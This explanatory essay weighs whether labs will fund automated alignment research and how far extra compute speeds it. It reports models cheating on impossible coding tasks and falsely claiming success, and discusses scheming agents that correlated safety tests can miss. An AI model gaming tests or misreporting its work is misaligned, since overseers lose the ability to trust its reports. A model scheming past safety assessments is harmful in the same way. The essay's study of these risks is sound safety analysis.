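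Anthropic similarly dropped a promise in 2026 to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explains that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The same objection would apply to a promise to give a quarter of all compute to safety.

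Amodei disputes that Anthropic always puts commerce first. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that the company has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists examples he has given, including the delay of Claude Mythos and the company's refusal to sell to Chinese firms. These sacrifices count against the view that no laboratory will ever pay for safety, but each was a single decision about a product or a market, and none committed the company to giving safety a continuing share of its compute.

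#### Five per cent now, more later?

AI laboratories already employ many human researchers and assign most of them to capabilities, so they may do the same with AI researchers. If a laboratory gives 5% of its resources to safety today because it has to keep up with its rivals, it will probably face the same pressure when it builds human-level AI, with rivals a few months behind. Plans to automate alignment research often assume otherwise, expecting a laboratory to direct most of its AI researchers to alignment once they are good enough.

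The laboratory could answer that today's models aren't very dangerous and that it will change its priorities when the danger is closer. This policy is coherent, and Gan's model offers only limited evidence against it because the model starts at the Automated Coder milestone. But outsiders can't distinguish a laboratory that sincerely plans to switch from one that will find another reason to wait. OpenAI tried to commit in advance with its 2023 pledge, but managers still put other uses of compute ahead of the team's requests when they set the budget.

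Alignment's share of compute may not need to rise much. At Gan's growth rate, a constant 5% share contains eight times as much compute after 18 months, and each chip runs a more capable AI researcher. Automation may also speed up alignment research more than capabilities research, because much alignment research needs fewer experiments. Suppose both fields get ten times as much labour with no extra compute for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55, capabilities research would go 3.5 times as fast. If the exponent for alignment were 0.8, a number invented for illustration, alignment research would go 6.3 times as fast. Even a correct exponent would show only which field speeds up more, not whether alignment research would finish in time.

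A small, steady share is also easier for the rest of the company to accept, because a safety team that takes 5% of the chips and never delays a release gives its colleagues little to complain about. That acceptance could weaken if the team ever found a good reason to delay a release.

#### Making safety cheaper

Laboratories might accept expensive safety measures more readily if they applied them only where they mattered. The Effective Altruism Forum post *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving costly, specialised agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry a catastrophic risk. If 1% of tasks cost ten times as much, total costs rise by 9%. If they cost 100 times as much, the total almost doubles. The laboratory would also need to identify those tasks in advance.

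If a company's agents performed fewer dangerous tasks, running them safely could take less compute, which would leave more for research. This wouldn't much reduce the compute that the research itself needs, because an experiment on a new training method takes the same amount whatever tasks the agents perform.

Whether such savings would reach alignment researchers depends on how laboratories make decisions. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a common model in which a developer will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and chooses the measures that give the most safety for the usefulness lost. Under that model, a safeguard that sacrifices less usefulness leaves room for more safety work. But the post cautions that developers don't necessarily choose this way. For instance, a laboratory that adopts the measures its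 competitors use would have no set amount of usefulness to give up for safety, and would keep the savings.

### Rules for every laboratory

If competition stops laboratories from paying, a law that applies to all of them should help. The AI Futures Project presents this uniformity as an advantage of compute shares over risk assessments, because a government couldn't easily use a required share to punish one company it disliked. Mandatory publication would help too. If three laboratories each used 25 units of compute for safety research and published the results, each would pay for 25 units and benefit from 75.

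The same percentage would burden some companies more than others. A company with many customers could easily meet a requirement to use at least 70% of its chips to serve them, while a new company with few customers might have to leave chips idle. The rule would also preserve the leader's advantage in capabilities research. If each company could use 5% of its chips for this research, a company with a million chips could use 50,000, and one with 100,000 chips could use 5,000.

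In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a later and narrower intervention. They want the government to set a threshold for when automated AI R&D is likely to pose severe risks. If R&D crosses that threshold, companies would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. One condition is that the policy must not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories. They are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm, and their incentives would not set a fixed share for safety.

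So far the United States has only voluntary commitments. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 has no legal force, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The accord describes what the companies "believe" they "should" do about controls and audits but does not change their commercial incentives.

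An American law would not bind Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if US development stopped completely, partly because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. It thinks a US rule could gain at most about a year unless China adopted a similar one. A laboratory required to devote 25% of its compute to safety for that year would provide as much compute, relative to its size, as one that devoted 5% for five years.

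## Would more compute buy proportionally more alignment progress?

A quarter of a laboratory's compute for one year probably wouldn't produce as much alignment research as a twentieth of it for five years. Some tasks may still need people, AIs working at the same time may repeat one another's work, and some steps can't start until others have finished. People may also be unable to tell whether the results are right, in which case more compute could produce more research without making anyone safer.

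### Tasks that people still do

Suppose a project consists of 100 tasks that each take a person an hour. If AI systems do 90 of them instantly, people still need ten hours for the rest, so the project goes ten times as fast. If AI systems do 99, it goes 100 times as fast. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, an online essay about OpenAI's 2023 plan, applies this rule, known as Amdahl's law, to alignment. Even one thousand years of work a week, the low end of what Leike hoped for, would require AI systems to do about 99.998% of the work.

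In practice AI systems take some time too, and more compute can reduce it. If they do a share *p* of the work at *s* times human speed, then:

*speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)*

| Speed of AI systems on their tasks | Speed-up with 90% automated | Speed-up with 99% automated |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 5.3x | 9.2x |
| 100x | 9.2x | 50x |
| 1,000x | 9.9x | 91x |
| Instant | 10x | 100x |

If speed rises in proportion to compute, the first tenfold increase in compute in the 90% column yields 1.7 times as much progress, and the next yields only 8% more.

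Reviewing the results may be the hardest task to hand over. In the essay's example, AI systems write papers that would each take a person 100 hours, and a human researcher needs an hour to read and judge each one. This limits the speed-up to a factor of 100. Checking only one paper in ten would raise the limit to 1,000 but leave the other nine without human review.

About 500 chips, plus whatever the experiments need, could produce enough papers to keep a laboratory's 100 reviewers busy. By the earlier estimate, the 20,000 chips in OpenAI's 2023 pledge could do the thinking of 90,000 researchers working around the clock. At 100 hours per paper, that comes to 7.9 million papers a year, enough to occupy about 3,900 full-time reviewers, or about one for every five chips.

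Amdahl's law limits the speedup only while some tasks stay manual. A commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* imagines a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times human speed, and expects pure mathematics to go more than 1,000 times as fast. That seems right if the copies do everything mathematicians do, including checking proofs. In alignment, people have a reason to do some of the checking themselves even when AI systems could do it, because the research is partly meant to establish whether to trust those systems.

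Economists have studied the same limit for AI research in general. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), tasks that lag behind take up a growing share of the cost of research and eventually set its pace. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI systems to help much more with some parts of the work than others. Progress would then come in "growth spurts" that fade as the remaining parts become the bottleneck. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, are more optimistic, because in one model fast enough automation overcomes the bottleneck. But they point out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

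### Duplicated work

Two research groups that independently write the same paper have added only one paper's worth of knowledge. A simple way to represent this is to give the number of researchers working at the same time an exponent below 1:

*progress per year ∝ researchers^λ*

If λ is 1/2, progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so 100 times as many make ten times as much progress. The value 1/2 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured λ for alignment research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 3/4 for technological research in general, and at that value 100 times as many researchers make about 32 times as much progress.

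If progress scales with the square root of the number of researchers, five times as many researchers make about 2.2 times as much progress in a year. The original number would make five times as much by working for five years, so a laboratory that concentrates the same compute in one year gets less than half as much progress from it.

Automated researchers could duplicate more work than people do, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and blind spots. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. The agents in Anthropic's first alignment project soon settled on similar ideas when researchers didn't give them different starting points. But automated researchers can share code and experiment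 records immediately, and a new copy can start with everything its colleagues know. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together, and thinks developers could eventually make them more diverse than a human team.

Historical data on AI research seem to suggest better returns. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates for three areas of AI research, in which software efficiency doubled 1.2 to 1.9 times for each doubling of cumulative research effort. By these estimates, efficiency grew more than proportionally to effort. But the data come from years in which the field grew gradually, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a laboratory multiplied its researchers by a thousand overnight.

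Trammell argues that a field can use only so many researchers at a time, and that this limit rises as people develop better ways to divide the work and combine the results. The usual economic models leave this limit out, and researchers have barely studied it. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

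### What larger teams of coding agents gained

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, ran a similar test on programming. Each of their 200 main tasks gave the agents a working program they could run but not read, along with its documentation. The agents had to write a new program that behaved the same way, and hidden tests scored the result. In each team, a lead agent gave subtasks to workers and combined their work.

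Teams in which every agent used the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored higher than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. The gains were largest on easy tasks.

Samway and colleagues then kept Sol as the lead and gave it between two and 16 workers running Luna, a much cheaper model. When the workers explored the original program and helped to plan, two of them raised the score by 3.2% over a single agent, and 16 raised it by 7.1%. Eight times as many workers produced 2.2 times the gain, an exponent of about 0.4. The exponent is rough because a test score isn't a measure of research progress and each team size had only one run.

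When the workers wrote or tested code, the score stopped improving beyond four workers. Extra programmers split the code into more files for the lead to combine, and extra testers found little that was new.

How a team used its compute mattered more than the team's size. A Sol lead with 16 Luna planners came within 1.4 points of a team of about five Sol agents, at 70% lower cost. But when Luna workers wrote code, the result was worse than Sol working alone. Adding weaker agents also did not make up for a less capable lead, since a team of Luna workers led by Terra, a mid-sized model, scored 10.3% below a single Sol agent.

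These results apply only partly to alignment research. The agents' most useful work was running an unfamiliar program to find out how it behaves. Some alignment research similarly involves putting an AI model in many situations to see what it does, and that kind of work may keep benefiting from more agents. But the best division of labour depended on the task. On a second set of problems that came with an outline of the code, extra agents helped most by writing the code.

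The plateau at four workers also applies to a single program with one lead. A laboratory could give 10,000 agents 1,000 separate problems, and progress would then be limited by the supply of worthwhile problems. But somebody would eventually have to combine the results to judge whether a model is safe, much as the lead had to combine its workers' code. Hidden tests showed whether the lead had succeeded in the programming study, but alignment researchers have no such tests for a future AI system.

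### Steps that must happen in order

In a toy model from an online forum post, solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can divide 900 of these into separate five-year projects. The other 100 consist of four lines of work that each take 25 years, because every step builds on the one before. The whole programme takes 25 years with 184 people, 180 on the five-year projects and one on each long line, and it would still take 25 years with 10,000 people.

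AI researchers could shorten the long lines of work by thinking faster. In Dean's calculation for *AI 2027*, the same chips could run many copies at 45 tokens a second or far fewer at 1,350. If 100 tokens match a second of human research and the copies work around the clock, each long line would take the slower copies almost 13 years and the faster ones about five months. The faster copies use about 15 times as much compute per token, but only the four long lines need that speed, so they would account for a small part of the total compute.

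The calculation applies only to steps that consist of thinking. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. If researchers had to study each large model and change their method before training the next, ten such runs alone would take at least two and a half years. A laboratory could shorten this by improving an existing model in stages or by finding more efficient training methods, but it is unclear how much time either would save.

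Researchers disagree about how much alignment work must be done in sequence. The toy model's author thinks that many people can study the behaviour of existing systems at once, but that theoretical work may have to wait until someone finds the right concepts. An answer in the online discussion *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* cites an interview in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears to reject the idea that safety research is harder to divide up than AI research.

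### Correct results and a wrong safety assessment

The discussion so far has treated every extra result as progress. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute question this. They worry that an automated programme could produce convincing research that leads people to deploy a dangerous system, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work.

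One model of automated alignment research involves a series of increasingly capable AI agents. Agent N and human researchers look for ways to align Agent N+1. They then combine their evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. The plan works only if the first agent isn't scheming and each step up in capability is small enough for the previous agent to handle.

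At first, people choose the goals and put together the assessment, while agents run experiments and search for problems. Later, the agents invent their own research methods and measures of success and write more of the assessment. People then act like a funding body that reviews the results of its grants.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether the answer is right, and fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those people systematically misjudge, and two of these are central to a safety assessment. One is deciding what an experiment on a weaker or deliberately faulty model implies about the real one, which researchers have to do because they can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious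 harm. The other is combining evidence whose errors are related.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers start with a 50% chance that the next agent is scheming. They run ten tests, each of which would miss a scheming agent 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tests' errors are independent and no test finds anything, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 170,000. It falls less if the tests tend to miss the same scheming agents.

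Suppose all ten tests rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, every test will find nothing whether or not the agent is scheming. Ten clean results would therefore leave a 9% chance of scheming, and a thousand more from tests based on the same theory would still leave it at 9%. Even if every test were carried out and reported correctly, an assessment that treated the tests as independent would understate the chance of scheming by a factor of more than 15,000.

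Human research has this problem too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect it to be worse when AI agents do the work:

- Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that people are least likely to notice.
- AI agents make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers may not think to look for.
- Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make related mistakes.
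- There will be far more research to read, and reviewers may feel pressure to hurry.
- A solution for superintelligent systems may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

The direct evidence for these claims is limited. The paper cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples, but it acknowledges that many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch. Its argument is mainly about future systems working on harder problems. Later experiments would reveal the mistakes in most sciences, but a mistake in alignment research might not be discovered until a misaligned system is deployed.

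They conclude that developers have to train agents to do these hard-to-judge tasks well the first time. One approach is to train agents on similar tasks that people can judge and rely on the skill carrying over to the harder ones, but nobody can measure whether it carries over without a way to judge the harder tasks. The other approach is scalable oversight, in which people and AI systems break a judgement into easier parts. Some parts still need judgement, and existing methods don't explain how to recombine answers whose errors are related.

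Bowkis and colleagues recommend research on both approaches, using problems whose answers are already known. Non-experts could use AI help to judge work that experts can check, or agents could continue completed research projects that are too recent to be in their training data. One team could hide errors in a collection of papers for another team to find. They also suggest training agents to replace a large body of research with a few new studies that convey as much of it as possible. People would then have less to read and fewer results to combine.

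### Starting with research that people can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks much of the necessary work can be checked. He compares most experimental alignment research to ordinary science, since its results need interpretation but lead to predictions that other experiments can test. Conceptual research, such as identifying a new way a system might become dangerous, is harder to evaluate because people can only think and argue about it. Their record in fields that depend on this, such as philosophy and futurism, is much weaker than in science.

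He would automate experimental work first and do a huge amount of it. Much of it would aim to improve how people evaluate AI systems and their research. Automated researchers could compare many forms of scalable oversight, examine the insides of models in far more detail, and study how training on one kind of task affects behaviour on another. People could then use the improved methods to decide how far to trust AI systems with conceptual research, so the compute used for checkable research would make later compute more useful.

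Carlsmith doesn't expect checking to become easy just because a lab can run more checkers. He doubts that a giant team of average online workers could evaluate a new string theory paper, even if they divided it into small parts and listened to AI systems debate it. But an automated researcher at the level of the best human experts is easier to check than a superintelligence, because people already evaluate such experts' work.

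Carlsmith's plan requires more than time, staff, money and compute. Either the AI systems must not be scheming, or people must be able to check their work well enough to use it anyway. Developers also need examples of good alignment research and expert feedback, which are scarce in a young field, and they must put real effort into adapting their systems to the work. Carlsmith thinks that holding back AI capabilities to gain time would remain extremely important even if the automation succeeded.

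Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that assembling a safety assessment requires judgements that no experiment can settle. He is cautiously optimistic that the first trustworthy automated researcher will need few enough of these judgements for people to make most of them. If he is wrong, people would need AI help with conceptual research before they had an AI system they could trust to provide it.

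The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between them in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He thinks alignment needs ways to turn more compute into better honesty, monitoring, obedience to people's intentions and behaviour among groups of agents. He says this will take several rounds of experiments, and that AI systems can help but won't be "a magic bullet". He rejects both the view that current models are aligned well enough for automated researchers to take over from here and the view that alignment is missing just one clever idea.

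If Barak is right, more compute helps only when there are methods that can use it, and the rounds of experiments will still take time. He is encouraged that models have so far shown no very significant scheming or collusion, so developers can use them to monitor one another, and that alignment has kept improving beyond the point where people could reliably supervise everything.

### What the limits do to the estimate

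In the formula for total compute, duplicated work increases *N*, the number of researcher-equivalents needed for a given amount of progress. The need for human review limits how large an *N* a laboratory can use.

The table below shows what it would take to get 10 or 100 times the progress of 100 agents. The estimates use the cost of $22.50 per agent-hour from Anthropic's April project and assume that agents work all year, every 100 agent-hours produce one paper, and a person spends an hour reviewing each paper.

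| Progress, compared with 100 agents | λ | Agents | Cost per year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1 | 1,000 | $197 million | 44 |
| 10x | 3/4 | 2,200 | $420 million | 94 |
| 10x | 1/2 | 10,000 | $2 billion | 440 |
| 100x | 1 | 10,000 | $2 billion | 440 |
| 100x | 3/4 | 46,000 | $9.1 billion | 2,000 |
| 100x | 1/2 | 1 million | $197 billion | 44,000 |

The cost of a hundredfold increase ranges from $2 billion to $197 billion, depending only on how much the agents duplicate one another's work. The highest figure is about 12 times what OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025, and the 44,000 reviewers would be about 1,750 times the size of its former Superalignment team.

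The same limits can reduce the amount of compute worth buying. In this example, a laboratory with 100 reviewers could use only about 2,300 agents, which would cost $450 million a year. Before adding agents, the laboratory would have to hire more reviewers, find a faster way to review, or trust AI systems with more of the checking, because otherwise nobody would read the extra papers. Larger experiments would still raise the cost. At the $254 per agent-hour estimated earlier for research on trillion-parameter models, the same 2,300 agents would cost about $5 billion a year.

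Research steps that must happen in order take a minimum amount of time, which more compute can't reduce. If the research needs ten three-month training runs one after another, it will take at least 30 months, so a laboratory with a one-year lead can't finish before its lead runs out, however many chips it has. It would need a longer lead or a method that requires fewer runs.

If people can't check the results, perhaps no amount of compute would be enough. In the example of the ten tests, the chance of scheming stays at 9% no matter how many more tests the laboratory runs on the same theory. To bring it below 1%, researchers would have to become about 99% confident in the theory itself. Compute could help if it were used to run a different kind of experiment that could show the theory to be wrong. If no such experiment exists, more compute would only produce more reassuring results.
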